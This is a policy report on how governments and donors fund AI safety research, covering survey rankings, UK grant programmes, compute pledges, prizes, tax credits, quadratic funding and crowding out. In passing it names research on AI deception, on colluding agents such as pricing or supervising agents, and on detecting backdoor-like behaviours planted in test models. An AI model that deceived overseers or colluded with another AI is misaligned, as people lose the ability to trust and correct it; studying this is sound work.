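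Researchers outside the companies do not automatically fill the gaps either. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 across the whole field, nearly all of them from machine-learning and language-processing venues. Interpretability, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and alignment training account for 72 per cent. Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risks together account for 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent. The count can miss company reports and papers that never reach a conference, so the true share for these neglected topics may be higher. But academics have their own reasons to avoid a subject, such as difficulty publishing on it, and public money may have to overcome those too.

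Companies sometimes pay for research that offers them little immediate profit. Anthropic's researchers pioneered the study of model organisms, according to Delaney and colleagues, and OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe. These examples do not show that companies pay for enough foundational research.

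### What specialists would fund

Counting papers shows where companies are absent, but they may be absent from some areas because those areas are not worth studying. A survey by O'Brien and colleagues gives some idea of which gaps matter. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they asked specialists to choose the fields they knew and rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements about each research area in those fields. The "importance" statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. The "tractability" statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gave a "promise" score of up to 25.

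Predicting which new abilities will appear as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. It was followed by tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (20.22), tests for deception and related behaviour (20.19), and monitoring of AI agents (19.70). The lowest scores went to general theories of how neural networks learn, with the mathematical study of how training searches for good settings last at 4.67.

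The scores can be roughly compared with Delaney and colleagues' paper counts, although the two sets of categories do not match exactly.

| Area | Company papers, 2022–24 | Promise scores of similar areas |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human and AI feedback | 31 | 8.7 to 14.4 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 10.9 to 17.5 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 19.1 to 20.2 |
| Safety by design | 2 | 8.0 to 13.1 |
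| Model organisms | 1 | 15.7 |
| Safety among multiple AI systems | 0 | 16.6 to 18.3 |
| Control | 0 | 17.0 |

Companies published most on feedback, where the specialists surveyed saw less promise in extra funding. The specialists rated control and safety among multiple systems well, though companies had published no papers on either. Companies also neglected safety by design, which means designing AI systems that researchers can verify are safe. The specialists were not enthusiastic about it, and their opinions varied more on it than on any other area.

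The exact ranking is not very reliable. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 of the 105 areas because too few people had rated them, including everything on privacy, fairness and accountability. Two of the 15 areas they list as most promising do not meet their own requirement of an average of at least 4 on both scales. People rated their own fields, so it is not surprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and worth funding.

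The $10 million limit also disadvantaged expensive research. Strict control over access to a model's weights scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and securing the supply chain for AI hardware and software scored 4.57 and 3.00. Governments can afford such projects more easily than most funders, so a low overall score is not necessarily a reason for a government not to fund them.

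### Philanthropy as a third source

Private donors have started to fill some of these gaps. Pirate Wires (2026) reported in July that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had committed $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit founded the month before. According to Resolution, $108 million of this is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing power it needs. By comparison, the Alignment Project's first 60 grants came from a fund of £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

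The money is going to research that companies seem least likely to do. In its founding statement, Resolution wrote that the experimental research at AI companies was unlikely to provide confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that things will go well. It plans to combine theory with experiments and to automate much of the work, but concedes that all its projects could fail. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, helped propose "debate" in 2018, a method in which two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning and a person picks the winner.

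The grant was part of a rapid expansion. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that most of the grants of over $20 million that the funder has made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Other non-profits have several donors. FAR.AI, a research organisation, raised over $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters.

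Philanthropy therefore weakens the case for some government grants. An official who used the 2024 count of company papers to find neglected research might now fund work that a donor already supports. But much of the money comes from one organisation, so its mistakes could affect the whole field. Resolution started with Coefficient Giving as its only funder. Philanthropic funding may also depend on the AI industry's success. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next $40 billion a year of philanthropic money depended on two companies' stock-market listings. Successful listings could soon give safety research more money than it can easily use, while poor ones might leave governments as the only large source of independent funding.

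### A test for public money

The case for public money is strongest when a project benefits the public, whoever pays for it can't keep the gain, nobody else would do the work, and it does little to speed up capabilities, meaning the development of more powerful AI. The table applies these four criteria to five possible projects.

| Project | Who gains | Can the payer keep the gain? | Would it happen anyway? | Does it speed up capabilities? |
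|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misuse filter for one product | The developer, its customers and possible victims | Mostly | Usually | Very little |
| Interpretability theory | All developers and the public | Partly, through recruitment and better products | Much of it | Possibly |
| Mathematical guarantees of safety | Everyone, if they work | Hardly | Not at companies, but donors and governments pay for some | Very little so far |
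| Independent tests | The public, customers and regulators | No, if the results are public | Companies run tests, but not independent ones | Somewhat |
| Safety among many interacting agents | Everyone whom the agents affect | Hardly, because blame is shared | Partly | Quite possibly |

A company that sells a chatbot should pay for its own misuse filter. The filter prevents scandals and makes the product easier to sell, so a grant would mostly save the company money. The company may still make the filter too weak because it does not bear all the harm from misuse, but it would make more sense for a government to require a better filter than to subsidize one.

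Interpretability is a harder case because public money could easily pay for work that Anthropic would have done anyway. A funder would do better to choose particular projects, using the survey as a guide. Checking whether interpretability methods work scored 17.5, while identifying the individual features and circuits inside a network scored 10.9. Universities can do much of this research because it does not require the largest models.

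Mathematical guarantees pass the test more easily. A company gains little by keeping a proof of safety secret, since the proof reassures people only if they can check it. The research has little to offer current products, and the resulting systems may at first be less capable than ordinary ones. But other funders are already active. Delaney and colleagues mention £59 million from ARIA, a British government research agency. A new non-profit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), intends to define safety precisely and design systems that provably meet the definition, much as cryptographers do for security. The greater doubt is whether such guarantees are achievable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading supporter of related theory, has moved away from it because it no longer expected significant results in time. The four questions do not test whether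 a project is neglected because it is unlikely to succeed. But the survey ended in March 2025, and the odds may be better now if AI tools speed up theoretical work as much as Resolution hopes.

Independent tests deserve public money because a developer gains from a test that looks rigorous and is easy to pass. Hiring an outside tester only partly solves this, since testers who want more business have a reason to be lenient. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and philanthropists support this research however much companies do. Tests also carry risks. To find out what a model can do, testers often have to build tools that make it better at the task, and a published test gives developers a target. Guest and colleagues also worry that a good result may create a false sense of security, because a test can miss serious problems.

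The best candidate of the five is safety among many interacting agents. An early example of the problem was the "flash crash" of 2010, when interactions among automated traders unintentionally helped to wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market for a short time. Specialists rate the research highly, and one company can't easily do it alone because it may need access to its competitors' systems. Companies will do some of it as they sell more agents, because customers want agents that work well together. A public funder should therefore concentrate on what customers will not pay for, such as detecting collusion. Two sellers might welcome it if their pricing agents learned to keep prices high, and a developer that uses one AI system to supervise another needs to know whether the two could collude.

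The answers in the table are judgements, and those in the third column of answers are the least certain because nobody outside a company knows its research plans. Even a correct answer may stop being true if the company cuts its own spending after receiving a grant.

### Capability research under a safety label

One objection to any safety programme, public or private, is that researchers who want to build more powerful AI can get safety funding by describing their work as safety research. Guest and colleagues take this objection seriously because both kinds of research need the same skills and computers, and reasonable people disagree about which is which. They think the danger is greatest when funders give out large sums without specifying exactly which safety problems they want solved.

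The overlap can cause trouble even if everyone is honest. Guest and colleagues cite a project that enabled models to handle longer texts, which its researchers said would not have been possible without ideas from interpretability. Human feedback made GPT-4 more useful, which probably helped OpenAI earn more money for training its successors. The top-ranked area in the survey has the same problem, and one respondent feared that better predictions of new abilities would help developers produce them.

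How much this matters depends on what would have happened otherwise. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that an accidental discovery by a safety researcher may add little, because so many people are already trying to make AI more powerful. The effect on revenue is harder to dismiss, because a safety technique that makes a product much more useful can fund a lot of further development. Safety research can also backfire without making AI more powerful, if it makes a system more obedient to an owner who wants to misuse it. Guest and colleagues recommend guarding against this by keeping powerful models away from malicious people, which a research grant cannot do.

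One proposal for dealing with mislabelled research is to have applicants explain in detail how a project reduces risk and have outside experts look for flaws in the explanation. A funder could also share some results only with people who work on safeguards, though fewer people could then check those results or build on them.

Refusing to fund anything that might make AI more useful would be a mistake. It would rule out much of the research on interacting agents and favour methods that developers have no commercial reason to adopt. The overlap between safety and capability research lets capability research pass as safety research, but it also gives companies a reason to use what safety researchers discover.

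## Ways for governments to pay for safety research

Governments can pay for safety research in advance with grants, or pay only for results with prizes. Some methods let officials pick the projects, and others leave the choice to scientists, companies or donors. Britain has tried several of these methods, so most of the examples here are British.

| Method | Who chooses the projects | What it suits | Usual problem |
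|---|---|---|---|
| Open grants | Expert reviewers, from whatever researchers propose | Trying many new ideas at once | Funding may stop after one round |
| Government institute | The institute's managers | Tests that need confidential information | Low pay, and access that companies can withdraw |
| Director-run programme | One person with a budget | A single goal that needs several teams | Everything depends on that person's judgement |
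| Computing power and model access | Whoever controls the machines or models | Experiments on large models | It pays no salaries |
| Prizes and purchase promises | Nobody, since any team may try | Goals that a judge can check | Teams have to find their own money first |
| Tax credits | Companies | More of what companies already do | Companies relabel ordinary work as safety research |
| Matching of private gifts | Donors | Research that several donors want | Research without a donor gets nothing |

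### Open grants and the Alignment Project

In an open grant programme, researchers propose their own projects and expert reviewers choose among them. This suits a young field, because the funder can back many ideas without knowing which one is right. The main example in AI safety is the Alignment Project, a fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services computing credits, and venture capital from private investors for alignment methods that could become products. The smallest grants were £50,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

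The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British public funders, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several smaller funders joined later, and the total rose by £12 million to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase. Anthropic and OpenAI compete to sell models, and Amazon and Microsoft compete to sell cloud computing, yet all four supported research that their rivals could use. AISI did not publish the other partners' shares when it announced the new total, so it is unclear how much of the £27 million came from taxpayers.

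The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It had told applicants that the first stage would close on 10 September and that they would hear the outcome a week later. A week is very little time to judge 800 proposals, even short ones. Reviewers shortlisted 101 after considering each proposal's relevance, feasibility and originality, the team's ability, and whether anyone could act on the results. The timetable allowed each shortlisted team four weeks to improve its plan with help from a "research sponsor". Outside experts and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals.

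Sixty projects received an average of about £450,000 each. They made up roughly 1 in 13 of the applications and more than half of the shortlist. The number of applications shows that many researchers wanted the money, but not that the 740 or so rejected projects were worth funding.

AISI described three of the winners in detail:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building "Scientist AI". One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone.
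- The economists Dirk Bergemann, of Yale, and Stephen Morris, of MIT, are applying the theory of incentives to AI. One of their questions is what a system should remember and what it should deliberately forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, of Stanford, are studying a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. With today's methods it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a network will settle on.

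These projects show the value of open grants. An AI company probably wouldn't ask two economic theorists for help with its next product, and an official listing research topics might not have thought of it either. But the projects also raise two concerns for reviewers. The Stanford team will test whether a change to its method speeds up training and improves performance, so its work could help developers build more powerful systems as well as more predictable ones. And Bengio sat on the fund's advisory board while his organisation won a grant. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but a public funder should explain how it handles them.

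When the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the winners of the first round, it said that applications for the second would open in the summer of 2026. *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August, AISI wrote that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. The first grants are about a year old at most, so it is too early to judge the fund by the discoveries it has supported.

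Interruptions like this do damage because mathematicians who move into alignment on short grants, and the students they hire, need some idea of where their next funding will come from. At the launch, Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". He now leads Resolution, which could receive philanthropic funding worth more than four times the Alignment Project's whole budget.

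The AI Security Institute (AISI) also makes smaller grants. Its *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that pays between £50,000 and £200,000 per project and aims to decide on applications within about ten weeks. Applicants must propose research that would not otherwise happen. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers have reported on their progress. This protects taxpayers, but a university can wait for its money much more easily than a new non-profit can. A separate programme has funded 20 projects on the risks of using AI in systems such as hospitals, financial markets and power grids.

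### The multi-agent fund and programmes abroad

A grant programme can also be open to everyone but limited to one neglected subject. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. The fund's partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity), Google's charitable arm and ARIA, the British research agency.

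The fund covers four subjects: realistic environments for testing groups of agents, how networks of agents fail, the systems agents use to identify and trust one another, and methods for monitoring agents already in use. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, projects last one or two years and are funded in two tiers, up to $300,000 and up to $1 million. The fund could pay for only ten of the largest projects. Schmidt Sciences manages the applications, which closed in August, and the partners planned to choose the winners in the autumn.

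The partners' argument for the fund is much the same as the economic argument for public money. Lewis Hammond, research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, wrote in its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* that market forces would solve some of these problems while others would "fall through the gaps". That argument makes it odd that Google DeepMind, one of the largest companies in the market, is helping to pay. The company says no laboratory can solve the problem alone. The partners have not said how much each is contributing, so it is hard to tell from the fund's size how much the British government spends on the subject.

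Other governments have started with similarly modest sums. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for research on "Safe Learning-Enabled Systems", part of it from Open Philanthropy. Canada's 2024 federal budget included C$50 million over five years for a new AI safety institute. Singapore's safety institute grew out of a research centre that the government set up in 2022 with S$50 million. In 2025, the European Commission issued a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety. Officials use a tender to buy research they have already specified, so it suits a regulator that needs a particular test more than it suits basic science.

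### Research inside a government institute

A government can also hire its own researchers at a public institute. The institute's managers choose the projects and can change them within days if a new model behaves unexpectedly. An institute is also the natural place for confidential testing, because public employees can work with information that no company or ministry would send to a university, such as an unreleased model or classified details of a weapon.

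AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some from senior positions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge it "highly effective". They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and producing testing software that safety non-profits around the world have adopted. It has done this while paying less than the private sector. Its weakness is that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

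In-house research is less suitable for long, speculative projects. Ministers want answers about current models, and urgent tests can easily displace a ten-year programme in mathematics. An institute that finds a flaw in an unreleased model may also have to keep it secret, at least until the company has fixed it, so other researchers learn less from the work than they would from a published paper. AISI does both kinds of research. Its own staff test models, and outside researchers receive grants for more distant questions. The 2026 grant round disappeared, which suggests that the outside grants can easily lose out.

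### One director and one goal

ARIA hires programme directors, gives each a budget and lets them direct the research towards a goal. Reviewers of ordinary grants look for the best individual proposals, while a director looks for a set of projects that fit together. Choosing projects as a set is useful when one team's work is worthless without another's.

ARIA's safety programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that people could use powerful AI in critical systems under mathematical guarantees. For an electricity grid, for example, researchers would model the grid mathematically and state precisely what must never happen. An AI system would then design a controller and supply a proof that it obeyed the rules. A much simpler program, the "gatekeeper", would check the proof before anyone used the controller. The work needs theorists to invent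 the mathematical language, programmers to build the tools, machine learning specialists to train the AI system, and engineers to try it on a real grid.

ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to a single non-profit to do the machine learning. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare their proposals. Dalrymple cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that frontier models had improved faster over the previous year than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop most of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not just stop, and the chief executive agreed to do so.

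This was a good decision, and a grant committee might well have found it much harder to make. Dalrymple applied the "would it happen anyway?" test halfway through a programme, whereas most funders apply it only at the start. But the freedom to change course midway was hard on applicants, who had spent months on a competition that was then cancelled. It also means the programme can drift far from what the public first agreed to pay for.

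Nora Ammann, who has taken over as director of Safeguarded AI, has turned the programme towards making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. She explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that countries have become less likely to agree soon on using gatekeepers. The £18 million has therefore gone into tools for writing and checking proofs. Under the plan, ARIA now invites teams to build secure software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week stages, while another team tries to break what they have built. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

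Secure software is valuable, and the same tools may help people check code that AI agents write faster than anyone can read. Still, much of the new work uses AI to protect other systems, whereas the original plan was to make AI itself trustworthy, so only part of the £59 million should count as British spending on safety research. Dalrymple also expected AI companies to train their next models on the programme's free tools, which would make the models better at formal reasoning. He called this a "win-win", but by the test for what to fund, it is also a subsidy to more powerful AI.

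### Computing power and model access

Some researchers have salaries but lack computing power. A government can give them time on a public supercomputer, buy time from a cloud company, or persuade companies to donate it. It can also arrange access to models that the researchers could not otherwise study, or could not afford to run thousands of times. Whoever controls the computer or the model makes the final decision on which projects go ahead. This help suits experimental work and is of almost no use to theorists.

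In October 2026, Nvidia promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years, mainly for work on the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). That is $50 million a year, more than the first round of the Alignment Project. But the size of the pledge is easy to exaggerate, because the researchers will get computing capacity rather than grants, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), and universities cannot use that capacity to pay doctoral students.

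A pound of computing credit is worth a pound to researchers only if they would otherwise have spent that pound on the same company's services. If they would have spent the money on staff, the credit is worth less. It may also cost the donor less than a pound, since a company with idle machines gives up very little by lending them. Announcements usually still value credits at the full amount. Public money and donated computing can work well together, as they did in the Alignment Project, but adding them into one total is misleading.

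### Britain's October 2026 package

The British government's largest recent announcement has this problem. On 24 October 2026, shortly before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out spending on AI. Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) described it as a package of more than £600 million for AI security. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the individual items and reached £621 million. Of that, £415 million was for security, and the other £206 million was for purposes such as investing in British AI companies and training chip designers.

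| Item | Public money | Company contributions | Is it safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | None listed | Largely, along with testing and standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Up to £200m in credits, access and support | Only in part |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65m | None listed | No, biosecurity |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | None listed | No, cyber defence |
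| Centre for finding vulnerabilities | £70m | None listed | No, cyber defence |

Only the £120 million for AISI is mainly about the safety of AI systems. That is 29 per cent of the security money and 19 per cent of the £621 million. It covers testing new models and writing technical standards as well as research, and the Treasury did not say how much, if any, would go to outside researchers. The £120 million is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project.

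The AI Biosecurity Lab is harder to classify. It will begin with the early detection of biological threats and the faster development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Both would limit the harm from a pathogen made with AI, but they would be just as useful against a natural epidemic, and neither makes an AI system refuse to help create a pathogen. A government can reasonably spend more on vaccines than on alignment, but the two are not substitutes, and a large total for "AI security" may include little money for alignment.

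The companies' contributions to the lab are also non-cash. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Adding these to the £415 million gives a total of up to £615 million, which is easily confused with the "£600 million" in the headlines but has different components.

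### Prizes, purchase promises and tax credits

With a prize, the government names a goal and pays whoever reaches it. It does not have to guess which team is best, and it pays nothing for failure. It can also require the winner to publish the method, so that the inventor is rewarded and everyone else can use the method for free, which avoids the problem with patents.

Prizes need a clearly defined goal, which is difficult to set in AI safety. They would work for some problems. Officials could train a hundred models, hide a dangerous behaviour in half of them, and reward the first team to classify 95 per cent of them correctly. But a method that finds planted behaviours may miss those that arise by themselves, and teams would design their methods to win the prize. For other problems, such as how to supervise a system much cleverer than its supervisors, nobody yet knows what a winning answer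 would look like.

Prizes also favour rich teams. A team with a one-in-ten chance of winning £10 million has no financial reason to spend more than £1 million trying, and a university group may not have £1 million. Small grants for promising entrants would help. The October package includes £15 million for an AI challenge prize and, within the National Cyber Shield, £25 million for a fund to support innovators in AI and cybersecurity.

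A purchase promise is similar, except that the government promises to buy a product if somebody makes one that is good enough. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, so that manufacturers could count on customers in poor countries. A government could promise to buy software that monitors AI agents if the software caught a given share of attacks in an independent test. Governments will need such software for their own agents anyway. The method suits the last stage of development, when companies know roughly how to make something but doubt that anyone will pay for it. It does little for basic research, which doesn't produce anything to sell.

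A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on research. Companies choose every project, so the government needs no reviewers and the money arrives with little delay. However, an ordinary credit is far too small for research with very large spillovers. In the five-company example, where companies acting separately spend $10 million on research, a 20 per cent credit reduces the cost of each dollar of research to 80 cents. The companies stop when 10/R = 0.8, at $12.5 million. Reaching the best total, $200 million, would require a 95 per cent credit.

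If a tax credit covered 95 per cent of the cost of safety research, every company would relabel some of its other work to claim it. Making a chatbot more polite could qualify, and tax inspectors would struggle to dispute the claim. A credit also rewards secret research as generously as published research, unless the law requires publication. It doesn't help universities or charities that pay no tax. Tax credits are a reasonable way to get more of the research companies already like to do, but that research needs public help the least.

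### Matching and quadratic funding

When a government matches private gifts, donors choose which projects receive public money. This uses donors' knowledge, and they have a reason to choose carefully because some of the money is their own. But if the government matches every dollar, a single rich company can direct as much public money as it likes to its favourite project. Matching also gives donors only a weak incentive to give more. In the five-company example, dollar-for-dollar matching halves the price of research but raises the total only from $10 million to $20 million.

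Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a cleverer kind of matching, called quadratic funding or quadratic financing, in which the number of donors matters more than the size of their gifts. If the gifts to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on, the project's total funding is the square of the sum of their square roots:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Under quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts, and the government pays the difference between that total and the gifts. Suppose four companies each give a project $1 million. In millions, each gift has a square root of 1, the four roots add up to 4, and the square of 4 is 16, so the project receives $16 million. The companies pay $4 million of this and the government pays $12 million. If a single company gives $4 million, the square root is 2 and its square is 4, so the government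 adds nothing.

The formula is designed to stop free-riding. When four companies have given equal amounts, one more dollar from any of them raises the project's total by about four dollars. If each company values a dollar of research at only 25 cents, none would normally pay for it, although it is worth a dollar to the four together. Under quadratic funding, a company's dollar buys about four dollars' worth of research, so the company breaks even. Each company, acting in its own interest, therefore keeps giving until the last dollar of research is worth a dollar to all of them combined, which satisfies Samuelson's condition as far as the donors are concerned.

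In the five-company example, each company would give $2 million and the public would add $40 million. The total of $50 million is what a consortium would choose, and the companies reach it without negotiating. This is still far below the best amount because the formula leaves out the benefit to the public.

Trout deals with this by combining the scheme with compulsory insurance. Developers of the largest models would pay the government a fee for each training run, based on how likely a disaster was. To estimate the risk, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers. Safer methods would lower the fees, giving developers a financial reason to reduce the risk to the public. The fees would also fund the matching. If the fees covered the full expected harm in equal shares, each company in the example would gain 40·ln(R)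 from research, as it would under full liability. The companies would then give $8 million each and the public fund would add $160 million, reaching the ideal total of $200 million.

The formula depends on donors being separate and acting independently. Trout mentions two ways to cheat. In the first, which he calls fraud, one donor pretends to be several. A company that gives $4 million in equal parts through four subsidiaries gets the full $16 million for its project. If it used sixteen subsidiaries giving $250,000 each, it would get $64 million, of which the public would pay $60 million. A government could probably prevent this, because there are few frontier developers and it knows who they are.

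Collusion would be much harder to stop. Suppose four companies each have a favourite project and $4 million to give. If each supports only its own, every project gets $4 million and the public pays nothing. If each agrees to give $1 million to every project, they still spend $16 million between them, but every project gets $16 million and the public pays $48 million of the $64 million total. No company needs to care about any project but its own. Companies that did value all four would make the same gifts, so an inspector could not detect collusion from the figures. Frontier developers meet often, and a government that also brings them together to discuss research priorities would give them another opportunity to collude.

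A cap on public spending would limit the losses but would also weaken the incentive for honest donors. Trout recommends basic defences against both kinds of cheating. He cites studies with results consistent with the theory but accepts that the scheme needs more testing, so a government would be unwise to start with hundreds of millions of dollars.

Even without cheating, developers may be the wrong people to choose projects, because they want to reduce their fees and research that uncovers a new danger may increase them. A company would happily support a better way to control its models, but might hesitate to support a project to show that every company's models can hide their intentions. This is a reason to vet projects, though Trout thinks little vetting would be needed because developers would already know from the risk survey which dangers to reduce. A project gets nothing if no developer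 supports it, however useful it is to the public, and gets no public money if only one does. Independent tests and model organisms would therefore still need ordinary grants.

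## Whether public money adds to private research or replaces it

The third premise of the argument for government funding is that public money adds to what companies already do. Economists call research that would not have happened without public money "additionality", and they call a fall in private spending caused by public spending "crowding out". A programme that reduces private spending by as much as it spends has no additionality.

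Public research replaces private research when companies respond to it by doing less of their own. It can add to private research in two ways. It may fill a gap and leave private spending unchanged, for example if a government studies collusion between rival companies' agents and no company would have done so. It may also increase private spending by making companies' own research more worthwhile. A useful public test for deception should have this effect, because it would show a company which of its training methods reduce deception and so give it a reason to try more methods.

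### Grants and matching in the five-company example

In the example of five AI companies that share all their safety research, companies acting separately spend $10 million in total, and the best amount for society is $200 million. Suppose the government gives a university $8 million for the same kind of research. If the companies carried on as before, the total would be $18 million, and another dollar of research would be worth only 56 cents to each of them. They therefore cut their own spending to $2 million, which brings the total back to $10 million. Taxpayers get no extra research for their $8 million, and the companies have $8 million more to spend on other things, such as more powerful models.

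A grant of $30 million does better. Companies stop paying altogether, but they cannot cut their spending below zero, so the total rises to $30 million. Matching avoids replacing private money by lowering the price of research for companies. If the government pays 95 per cent of every research dollar, companies keep spending until the total reaches $200 million, of which they pay $10 million.

| Policy | Public money | Companies' money | Total research | Extra research |
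|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Small grant | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Larger grant | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Dollar-for-dollar matching | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 95 per cent subsidy | 190 | 10 | 200 | 190 |
| Very large grant | 200 | 0 | 200 | 190 |

(All amounts are in millions of dollars.)

Crowding out can't displace more than companies were already spending, which here is $10 million. That is enough to offset an $8 million grant entirely, but only a small part of a $200 million one. The $200 million grant costs the public only $10 million more than the 95 per cent subsidy, and it gives companies no reason to relabel other work as safety research.

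The small grant illustrates a general result. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986) that moving a little money among people who all contribute to a public good does not change the total contributed, because those who gain money give more and those who lose it give correspondingly less. A larger transfer changes the total because some people start or stop contributing. The review *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Peter Warr.

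Complete crowding out requires strong assumptions. The university's research must be a perfect substitute for the companies' own. The companies must know about the grant and already be spending at least as much as it provides. They must also care only about how much research exists, not who does it.

The last assumption is the least realistic, since a company that does its own research also gets good publicity and attracts researchers. Suppose each company gains an extra ln(r) million dollars from the r million it spends itself. Without a grant, the five companies spend $15 million. With an $8 million grant, they cut their own spending to about $10.7 million, so the total rises to about $18.7 million, an increase of a little under half of the grant. If the public money instead paid for a tool that raised each company's gain from 10·ln(R) to 15·ln(R), the companies would increase their own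 spending from $10 million to $15 million, even without the extra ln(r) gain.

The 95 per cent subsidy also depends on the assumption that somebody other than the companies pays for it. If the five companies paid for it equally through their taxes, and took this into account, each research dollar would cost a company 24 cents instead of 5. The total would then stop at about $42 million.

Andreoni (1993) tested the theory on human participants in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*. The theory predicted that taxing participants to fund a public good would reduce their voluntary gifts by the amount of the tax, but the gifts fell by less. Andreoni concluded that people get some private benefit from giving. Barbieri and Malueg found that in a version of the 1986 model where contributors have private information, each public dollar can displace less than a dollar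 of private contributions, exactly a dollar, or more. A government therefore cannot predict from theory alone how much private funding its spending will displace.

### Evidence from other fields

*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 35 years of statistical research on the question. Of 33 sets of results, 11 showed public money replacing private money on balance. Replacement was more common in studies of individual companies or their laboratories (9 of 19) than in studies of whole industries or countries (2 of 14).

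The more favourable results may be misleading, because a promising technology attracts public and private money at the same time, so the two can rise together even if neither causes the other. Public money can also raise scientists' pay, in which case companies spend more on research without doing more of it. But studies of individual companies can understate the effect of public money, because they miss the benefits that spread to other companies. David and colleagues declined to draw a general conclusion from such different programmes, but they explained how a well-meant programme can replace private money. Officials under pressure to show successes choose projects that are likely to be profitable, and companies would have paid for many of those anyway.

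One study in the review, by Toole, examines a case fairly similar to foundational safety research. When the stock of publicly funded basic medical research grew by 10 per cent, drug companies' own research spending grew by about 5 per cent, but only six to eight years later, which is a very long delay by the standards of AI. Drug companies can also sell what they develop from public research, whereas most safety methods can't be sold.

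Another study used interviews at 25 companies to estimate how federal money for energy research affected companies' own research spending. An extra federal dollar raised company spending by six cents over two years. Cutting a federal dollar reduced it by 25 cents over two years and another 19 cents in the third. If AI companies respond in the same way, a programme that starts and then stops, as the Alignment Project did after one round, could leave private spending lower than before it started.

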